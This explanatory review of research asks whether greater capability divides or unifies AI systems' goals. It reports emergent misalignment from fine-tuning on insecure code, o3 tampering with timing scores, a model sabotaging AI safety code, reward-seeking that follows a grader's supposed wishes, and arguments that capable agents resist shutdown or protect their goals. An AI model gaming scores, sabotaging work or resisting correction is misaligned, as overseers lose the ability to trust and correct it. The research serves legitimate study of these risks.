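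This is weaker evidence that safety and mathematics compete. The units may do something that nearly every task needs, such as keeping track of what the user asked. Switching them off would then harm both refusals and mathematics, even if training on mathematics never disturbed their role in safety. Checking whether switching them off also harms an unrelated skill, such as translation, would help test this explanation.

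A more direct test would be to hold these units fixed while training the model on mathematics. If Yan and colleagues are right, the model should keep refusing as before but improve less than usual at mathematics. If it refuses less anyway, something else must be causing the decline. If it keeps refusing and improves at mathematics as much as usual, then refusal and mathematics share units, but the model can improve at mathematics without changing them.

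### When a narrow fault spreads

The mathematics solutions in these experiments contained nothing harmful. Training on examples of bad behaviour can have a much broader effect, known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious advice and praised dictators in conversations unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

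A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. In that setting, the assistant was being helpful and not deceiving anyone. The change therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's character.

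Later experiments found the same pattern in small models and with training on material other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced it by training models with as few as 500 million weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice.

Models can also learn bad behaviour without anyone giving them examples. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, detected this in about 1% of o3's attempts at METR's tasks. In five of 24 attempts to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by making the clock record an implausibly short time.

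In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that had exploitable flaws. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests for other kinds of bad behaviour, which it had not been trained to do. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but not when working as an agent.

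The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but other misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. As in the experiment with the computer security class, the same behaviour had different effects depending on what it implied about the model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, offers an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. The team found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters that became stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model behave worse, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment. Training may more easily make a model resemble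 a character it has already learned to imitate than teach it one isolated bad habit.

In all these experiments, bad traits rise together. On the gradient account, training steps that strengthen one also strengthen the others. This is a shift in the model's character, almost the opposite of a conflict in which one part of the model pursues an aim that another part resists. A model that consistently behaved like a villain could have coherent goals. The shift was only partial, though, since the model trained on insecure code still answered most of the selected questions acceptably.

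These experiments do not show that growing ability damages a model's goals. The model trained on insecure code learned a bad habit but did not become more intelligent. Reward hacking is more closely tied to ability, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. But changing what the model was told about cheating removed most of the wider misalignment, so getting good at finding loopholes did not have to change its character so much.

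If bad traits rise together, good ones may too, which would make it easier to train a model to behave well. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, accepts this as mildly good news for today's models. It argues that what a model has learned to treat as good may still differ from what people mean by the word, and cites a model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because this would not be "appropriate or ethical". It also argues that a model can understand goodness without being motivated by it.

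## How growing abilities could set an AI's goals against each other

Several writers have argued that becoming more capable could cause an AI system's goals to break down or conflict with each other. These arguments are mostly theoretical, so their conclusions depend on whether their premises are true.

Suppose a company runs a messaging service with 1,000 accounts and tells an AI agent to protect its users. At first the agent assumes that a person operates every account. As it gets better at recognising patterns in messages, it discovers that people operate only 400 of the accounts. Programs that run errands for people operate another 400, and programs that send spam operate the other 200.

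### When a better model of the world breaks a goal

An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and what states the world can be in. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that an agent may have a goal defined in terms of one ontology and then adopt a better one. The agent faces an ontological crisis if nothing in the new ontology clearly matches the old terms, because its goal then no longer determines what it should do. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learned quantum physics, which does not treat atoms as clearly defined objects, it would need a new definition of temperature.

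The messaging agent has a similar problem. "User" could now mean all 1,000 accounts, the 800 that belong to people and their errand programs, or the 400 that people operate themselves. While the agent believed that every account was a person, it didn't have to choose between these meanings because they all covered the same accounts.

To show how an agent might translate its goal, de Blanc imagines one that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It wants to stand at the right-hand end, and it can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A computer program searched for the way of matching the two sets of positions that let the four-position and five-position models predict each other's results most accurately. It matched the two right-hand ends, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end.

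The new middle position has no clear counterpart. The program matched it to the old second position with a probability of 0.503 and to the old third position with a probability of 0.496. If the agent had originally wanted to stand in the second position, the new second position would be worth 1 and the middle about 0.5, so the agent could now partly achieve a goal that used to be all or nothing.

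The program also found different matchings depending on where its search began, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent using this method could therefore get a poor translation by bad luck. The method is also impractical for large models of the world.

Many changes of ontology are harmless. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still use tables, because their new picture of the world still contains them. Problems arise when a concept splits into several meanings, as "user" does. Even then, an agent that settled on one meaning would have a consistent goal, though perhaps a different one from before. Its goals would conflict only if it used different meanings in different situations.

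An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same whatever it believes about the world. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Contradictions that better reasoning could expose

Training gives a language model many values, often through separate examples, and nobody can check how they all fit together. Ten values make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 100 values make 4,950. A model that reasons better will work out more of what its values imply, so it may find more of these conflicts.

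The messaging agent might have learned that all users deserve equal protection and that programs deserve less protection than people. These values don't conflict as long as it believes that every user is a person. Once it learns that some users are programs, it has to give up one of the values or make an exception.

An agent also has a practical reason to examine its goals. An agent asked for a sales report will usually write a better one if it works out what the report is for. The same habit could lead it to ask why it follows users' instructions at all.

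But finding a contradiction doesn't have to leave an agent divided. The messaging agent might decide that equal protection was meant only for people, which would make its values more consistent. Its designers could not easily predict this decision, because they never told it which value mattered more. Or the discovery might change very little, just as people can understand why they get thirsty, and even decide not to drink, but still feel thirsty.

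### The sharp left turn

Soares predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* that AI systems will at some point become able to act effectively in situations far beyond their training, and that the restraints they learned in training will then fail. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons have a simple logical structure, so training tends to produce general competence from many different starting points. But a system can use general competence to pursue almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparable tendency for training to produce the goal its designers want. A system that plans well will also see that it can't achieve its goal if someone shuts it down. Its plans then conflict with its learned willingness to be shut down, and Soares expects it to follow its plans.

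Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped people do so. When people became intelligent enough to understand evolution, they invented contraception rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to spread their genes.

In the messaging example, the agent may have learned in training to ask a person before suspending an account. An agent that plans better might notice that it can limit an account to one message a day instead. This would stop most of the spam without triggering the habit of asking.

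One commenter on the essay argues that even if thinking accurately and pursuing a goal consistently have a similar logical structure, AI systems could become superhuman at science long before they became consistent enough to resist shutdown. Another questions the comparison with evolution. Evolution selected people's behaviour directly, whereas developers can build an AI whose model of the world, goal and planning method are separate. The commenter thinks this separation would help the goal carry over to new situations, but not enough to solve the problem.

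The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't think an AI's good answers to moral questions are much evidence against it, and he accepts that today's sceptics will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late. But he says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

Experiments on simpler agents can at least show how goals carry over to new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned one or more tasks in turn. They compared more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour, so an agent may pursue whatever stood out in training rather than what its designers intended.

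If Soares is right, the conflict between plans and restraints would end with a system that pursued one goal very effectively, though probably the wrong one.

### Parts with aims of their own

Some AI systems have parts that pursue different aims. *Intrasystem Conflict Causes*, an appendix to Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, calls this intrasystem goal conflict and notes that it may stop a system from behaving as a unified agent. The robot that switched between two ratings of the same risky strip had this kind of problem.

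Greater ability can make such a conflict worse even if no aim changes. Suppose the messaging agent has a security module that scores a point for every program it blocks, and a support module that scores a point for every blocked account it restores. If the security module can recognise only 50 of the 600 programs, it blocks 50 accounts a day and the support module restores them. If it learns to recognise all 600, the modules undo each other's work 600 times a day.

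The designers could end this conflict by giving both modules the same measure of success, such as the number of people who can use the service without receiving spam. The conflict comes from the system's design, and the gain in ability only makes it worse.

### Why a capable agent might settle its conflicts

There are also reasons to expect capable agents to become more coherent. One is the risk of a money pump, a cycle of paid swaps like the one with the parrot, the cat and the dog. Sensible aims can lead an agent into the same trap. Suppose it needs to rent one of three computer servers:

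| | Speed | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Server B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Server C | Worst | Middle | Best |

If the agent prefers whichever server is better in at least two respects, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with server A and $100, and a dealer charges $1 for each swap. The agent swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves it with the server it started with and $97. After 33 rounds it has server A and $1.

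Each of the three aims ranks the servers consistently, so the problem is how the agent combines them. Fixed weights would solve it. For example, if the best server in each column gets 3 points, the middle one 2 and the worst 1, and speed counts double, A scores 9, B scores 8 and C scores 7. The agent would then never pay to give up A. An agent that noticed it was losing money would have a reason to make this change.

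Stephen Omohundro gave another reason in 2008, when he argued that capable agents will usually try to protect their goals. If someone changed the messaging agent's goal from protecting users to selling advertisements, it would stop protecting them. That would be a bad result by its present goal, so an agent that could foresee it would have a reason to prevent the change. Better foresight should therefore make goals more stable.

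This protection has limits. If the messaging agent decides that only people count as users, it may believe that it has understood its goal properly for the first time, and so see nothing to resist. If an agent has two conflicting goals, each would also give it a reason to weaken the other. Its efforts to protect its goals could prolong the conflict or end it by eliminating one goal.

An agent is also more likely to complete a long task if it acts consistently. If it has a 1% chance of abandoning its aim at each step, it has a 37% chance of still pursuing that aim after 100 steps. Reducing the risk to 0.1% per step raises this to 90%. Developers who train agents to complete long tasks will therefore tend to favour those that stick to one aim. But an agent only needs to be consistent within each task. It could be honest throughout an accounting job and deceptive throughout a sales job, and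 still complete both.

### No theorem requires coherence

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, including completeness and transitivity, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't show that agents come to meet these conditions as they become more capable.

The money pump doesn't show this either. The agent loses money only if someone offers it the right trades, and it can protect itself without changing its preferences. If it refuses to pay for any server it has already given up, it will swap A for C and C for B but won't go back to A. It loses $2 at most, although its preferences between pairs of servers still form a circle.

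We could call this agent consistent by taking its past trades into account, but that kind of consistency wouldn't help us predict what it will do. If we can define outcomes in as much detail as we like, we can fit a utility function to any behaviour by giving a value of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that spins in circles all day would then count as perfectly coherent.

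The remaining argument is practical. Inconsistent preferences can harm an agent, and it may make them more consistent when the harm outweighs the effort of sorting them out. The strength of this pressure depends on the agent's circumstances. People often become more capable without resolving their conflicting wishes. Taking a course or making influential friends may help someone get what they want, but it does little to help them choose between conflicting wishes.

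### What training selects for

Training can also shape an agent's goals without the agent reasoning about them. In reinforcement learning, a trait tends to spread if answers with it score higher than answers without it, even if nobody meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. An important part of the equation is the covariance between a trait and success. Suppose 40% of a model's answers sound confident and score 0.7 on average, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.048. Because this is positive, training should make confident answers more common, even if the scores depend only on content. In a simple simulation, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

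Training has to shift a trait less to make it dominant if the trait is already common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tracks a behaviour's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. To reach 50%, a behaviour that starts at 1% must gain 4.6 on this scale, while one that starts at 10% must gain only 2.2. The developers used a related equation, with its constant fitted to a single training run, to predict how much each component of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Developers can therefore predict some effects of training quite well, though this test covered things they were deliberately rewarding.

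Reward-seeking may spread without anyone intending it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to do what the developers intend.

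The researchers separated the two by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. They fine-tuned another on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete a coding task.

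They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a run of reinforcement learning that did not include safety training:

| Promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders on matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training.

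However, reinforcement learning may not generally lead to reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training.

A single aim, doing what the grader rewards, would explain most of the choices the late version of o3 made in both conditions, even though it usually kept its promise in one and usually broke it in the other. Someone who didn't know what the model believed about its grader might think its values were inconsistent.

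### Why varied training could favour one aim

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

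Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training. If all of them are in one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread equally over 100 environments, each local habit can be reinforced only ten times, but a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough, and the rarer it is, the more variety is needed.

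Reward is also a simple goal. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains, a model that pursues reward for its own sake does not need extra reasoning to connect reward with some further aim. The same is true of several related goals, so training might produce one of those instead.

These arguments suggest that training could unite a model around one aim, and that the aim could be wrong. A reward-seeking messaging agent would only have to work out which accounts the grader counted, not what a user really is. If the grader checked only the accounts that people operate, the agent might let spammers attack the errand programs. Højmark and colleagues add that when no grader is present, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to what its developers intend. A model might also seek reward only to avoid being modified, and so protect some other goal.

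The prediction does not make a bad aim inevitable, because doing what users want also works across many environments and scores just as well wherever the grader judges correctly.

Selection can also preserve divided aims. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of copies of an agent that must choose between two objectives, when all the copies face the same conditions in each round. Suppose that finishing the task is the rewarded choice in 80% of rounds, that a different action is rewarded in the other 20%, and that only copies that make the rewarded choice survive and multiply. If every copy always finishes the task, the whole family dies out the first time that choice goes unrewarded. If each copy finishes the task with probability *f*, the family's long-run growth depends on

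0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*)

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. The most successful family therefore takes the less popular action 20% of the time, and selection maintains the mixture. This may describe developers discarding whole versions of an agent better than it describes ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights of one model.

### Telling a divided agent from a changed one

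The routes from greater ability to disturbed goals predict different results:

| Route | Likely result | What to look for in the messaging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological crisis | A clean change of goal or a divided agent | Whether "user" has the same new meaning in every situation |
| Exposed contradictions | A divided agent, unless it settles the conflict | Whether its choices depend on which value the situation brings to mind |
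| Sharp left turn | A clean change after a period of conflict | Whether restraints fail mainly where they obstruct its plans |
| Competing parts | A divided agent | Whether one part undoes another's work |
| Selection for reward-seeking | Unity around the grader's judgement | Whether its choices follow its beliefs about the grader |

Researchers could give the messaging agent many choices between protecting an account run by a person and one run by a program, before and after it learns about the programs. Suppose it protects each kind half the time before it learns about them. If it then protects people's accounts 95% of the time, however the researchers word the question, its goal has probably changed but remained consistent.

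If it still protects each kind half the time, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent might be choosing erratically or might always side with errand programs and never with spam programs. To find out which, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time, such as the type of program, the wording of the question or what the agent believes about its grader.

Ordinary tests of ability may reveal that an agent has conflicting goals, because an agent that keeps undoing its own work will complete fewer long tasks. These tests are much less likely to reveal that one goal has replaced another without conflict. For example, an agent that had come to protect only the accounts its grader checked could still get full marks.

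## Whether more capable models have more consistent preferences

More capable models should contradict themselves more often when choosing between outcomes if growing ability unsettles their goals, and less often if capable agents tend to resolve conflicts among their goals. Researchers have tested this by giving language models thousands of choices. In this work, a model "prefers" the outcome it chooses more often, whether or not it feels anything about either one.

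### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and put each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

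They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average, *μ*, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²) )

Φ uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, to turn the number in brackets into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which every *σ* is 1. The bottom of the fraction is then √2, or about 1.41, so a model should choose one outcome over another 84% of the time if the first outcome's average utility is 1.41 higher.

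Researchers find the values of *μ* and *σ* that best match some of the model's choices, then check whether those values predict the rest. If they do, a single ranking with some random variation describes the model's choices well.

### Inconsistency without a cycle

Researchers also take three outcomes at a time and count how often the choices form a cycle, as in the money pump. But a model can avoid cycles and still be inconsistent. Suppose it chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The majority choices give the ranking A, B, C, with no cycle, but the model chooses A over C less often than B over C, even though it usually chooses A over B.

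Whether this counts as following a ranking depends on how much variation we allow. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests how models rank seven moral principles, uses two thresholds. A model meets the looser one if it agrees with a ranking at least 50% of the time on every pair, and the stricter one if it agrees at least 90% of the time. The model in the example meets only the looser threshold.

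The 60% rate for choosing A over C is also suspiciously low. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C should be the largest of the three. With every *σ* equal to 1, the Thurstonian formula predicts the model will choose A over C 91% of the time. A rule called strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the higher of the other two figures.

The rule is too strict if some utilities vary more than others. If *σ* is 0.1 for A and B but 1 for C, the formula predicts 74% for A over C. But whatever the values of *σ*, it never predicts less than 70%, the lower of the other two percentages. The formula therefore cannot produce all three percentages in the example with any set of utilities.

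### Evidence that consistency grows with capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1% in the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, which for a 50% chance of $100 is halfway between the utility of $100 and the utility of nothing.

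Larger models also seemed more opposed to changes in their preferences. The researchers added outcomes in which one of the model's current preferences would later reverse. The larger the model, the more it tended to rank reversals of its strongest preferences below reversals of weaker ones. This fits Omohundro's argument that capable agents will protect their goals, although these models only stated a preference and did nothing to prevent a change.

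Different models' preferences also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A large model may therefore answer consistently because it has learned what people generally consider good, which it could do without sharing their values.

In most of these tests, the model's choice had no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten companies act on their choices. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, most of them from the website Quora, picked one and then answered it. More capable models tended to have fewer preference cycles (the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67) and stronger preferences.

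Part of this trend depends on how researchers treat models that favour options because of where they appear in the prompt. Suppose a model always picks the first option. Wang and colleagues put the options in a random order, so this model would in effect choose at random. Comparing three options in pairs takes three choices, which would have eight equally likely results. Two of those results are cycles, so the model would have a cycle rate of 25%. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so in their study the same model would pick each option in a pair 50% of the time and count as indifferent.

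Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over both orders on the grounds that models express indifference by picking the same letter every time. The averaging did make the fitted utilities more accurate. Wang and colleagues reply that same-letter choices are incoherent whatever causes them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a separate requirement, reflexivity, that changing an option's label should not change the probability of choosing it.

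When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, where models chose between tasks from real occupations and began work on one, leaving out the seven most biased models gave a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent growth in consistency may therefore come from weak models that choose by position.

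### Extending preferences to new cases

A model that consistently ranks the outcomes on a fixed list may not do so for outcomes that aren't on it. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. It used three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about an illness, for example, might run from slight relief to a full recovery.

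They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers a partial recovery to a new car, it should be at least as likely to prefer a full recovery to the same car. A model passed if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell from one step to the next. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with written reasoning switched off and on:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
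|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than Mini in both conditions. With reasoning on, it scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model that passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more consistent by training them to imitate larger ones, but they did not test this.

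The models could identify the better of two steps on the same ladder, and GPT-5.4 did so about 99% of the time. It could therefore prefer a full recovery to a partial one, but choose the partial recovery over the car more often than it chose the full recovery over the car.

The test is strict, because one small dip on any of a ladder's six moves from one step to the next counts as a failure. If a dip were equally likely on each move, and independent of the others, Mini's score of 74.3% would mean a 4.8% chance of a dip per move, and GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% would mean 8.5%. Both models usually moved in the right direction.

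A model can also pass if its choices don't change from step to step, since a flat line doesn't fall. This is reasonable if the other outcome is far better or far worse than everything on the ladder, but it makes a high score harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but its choices showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, though another company's model checked them.

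These results are evidence against the claim that preferences reliably become more consistent as models grow. They don't show that preferences reliably become less consistent either, because Nano was less consistent than both larger models in its family when reasoning was off.

### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each set contained 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

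The models broke strong stochastic transitivity more often than random variation around one ranking could explain, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain such choices, whatever the random variation. But their test assumes that the variation is the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets the variation differ between items, so choices based on a single ranking can still violate strong stochastic transitivity, as the 74% in the earlier example did. The test therefore rules out only the simpler version of the formula, in which the variation is the same for every item.

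Their own explanation is that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. This could produce the percentages that the Thurstonian formula cannot. Suppose that in ten rounds of choices a model uses these rankings:

| Ranking | Rounds |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 |
| A, C, B | 1 |

A then beats B in eight rounds, B beats C in seven, and A beats C in six. In most of the cases Chawla and colleagues studied, several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

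The number of rankings did not consistently rise or fall with capability. For the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. For the jokes, Gemma 4 needed about three and Gemma 3 needed one. Gemma 4's moral choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity, so switching between rankings can't fully explain these violations.

Several rankings also don't have to mean several values, because some models needed more than one ranking for factual questions too. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among the 50 US cities in two of its rankings, but 41st in its main one. Conflicting values can't explain different answers about a city's population, so the cause must be confusion about the facts. Similar confusion could explain some of the inconsistency in moral choices.

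### Preferences that don't act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for a prize they want, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations for an imaginary competition.

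Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. It wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. AI judges then compared the two without knowing which was which. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even when the promised outcome was saving 1,000 people, the models did no better work than in a competition with no stated prize.

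The models could have written better entries, and the judges could recognise the improvement. When the researchers told the models how important it was to do well, their entries beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. The prizes also had an effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

This is good evidence that the fitted utilities do not predict effort, but weaker evidence that the models have no aims, because developers want an assistant that works equally hard whatever the prize. A model's preferences might still influence what it recommends or what it refuses to do. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which preferences predicted models' advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available.

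### Which results bear on goals

These findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. A model can rank a fixed list without cycles, apply that ranking unreliably to new cases, and write an essay that doesn't reflect it.

Goal coherence concerns actions as well as choices, because a ranking that never affects what a model does is hardly a goal. Evidence from behaviour therefore bears on it most directly. Among the studies that found greater consistency in more capable models, Wang and colleagues' is the most relevant because the models had to start the tasks they chose. But choosing a question to answer is a small decision, and a model could make thousands of such decisions consistently without pursuing any aim for long.

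The ladder test is the next most relevant, because an agent at work constantly meets situations that aren't on any researcher's list. An absence of cycles on a fixed list is the weakest evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of such tests change with the wording, the subject and the model version. It recommends using them to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

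None of the studies found that more capable models generally have less consistent preferences, a pattern we would expect if gains in ability tended to divide a model's goals. But the studies compare models that differ in many ways, so they can't show how one model's preferences would change if its abilities grew.

### The effect of reasoning

Switching on a model's written reasoning changes neither its size nor its weights, so comparing the same model with and without reasoning is cleaner than comparing two different models. In the ladder test, reasoning raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4-Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the largest version. Nano with reasoning was more consistent than the largest version without it. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from answering too quickly rather than from conflicting values stored in the weights, which would still be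 there when the model took longer.

One argument is that better reasoning could divide a model's goals by exposing contradictions in what it has learned. Reasoning had the opposite effect here, but the ladders are a weak test of that argument. They vary one feature at a time, so careful reasoning about them would expose few contradictions.

The benefit of reasoning also varied between models. Reasoning raised the pass rate by only 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron-3-Super, and lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5. In the three GPT-5.4 models, it also reduced the share of comparisons with a clear upward trend, so part of their improvement may come from flatter lines. A model's size alone is therefore not enough to judge its consistency, and developers should test an agent with the reasoning setting it will use in deployment.

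Reasoning also doesn't seem to give a model's preferences more influence over what it does. When Zhou and Ackerman let their models reason before writing the essays, the models still did no better work for the outcomes they preferred.

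## Erratic failure and goal drift in longer tasks

A language model can choose between two outcomes in a single step, but an agent may take thousands of steps on a task. Mistakes can build up, so even an agent with consistent preferences might act erratically or lose track of the task.

Sohl-Dickstein suspects that the more intelligent something is, the less coherently it tends to behave, and he calls this the "hot mess" theory. In his 2023 survey, one group of scientists ranked living things, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

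These rankings may partly reflect how well people understand what they are ranking. A crow might pursue its aims as steadily as a sea anemone does, but we understand fewer of its actions. A less coherent agent isn't necessarily less effective, either. Suppose an agent's useful ability is its total ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. An agent with 100 units of ability and a share of 80% then has 80 useful units, while one with 200 units and a share of 60% has 120.

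### Splitting mistakes into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, tested the theory on AI models by measuring error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between attempts. They used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all much weaker than today's leading models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety. The models usually tried each question at least 30 times.

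Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model makes fewer mistakes and its results vary less. A model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 scores 0.25, while a better model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06 scores 0.75.

The software tasks show why this happens. The researchers checked which automatic tests each model's code passed, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the code passes a test with probability *p*, then

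bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

These add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate, and dividing the variance by this total gives *p*. On a single test, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate, so a model that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9.

Error-incoherence is more informative over many tests, where it can be used to identify the more erratic of two models with the same pass rate. A model that always passes half of the tests and always fails the rest scores 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5. The measure can mislead when one model is much better than the other.

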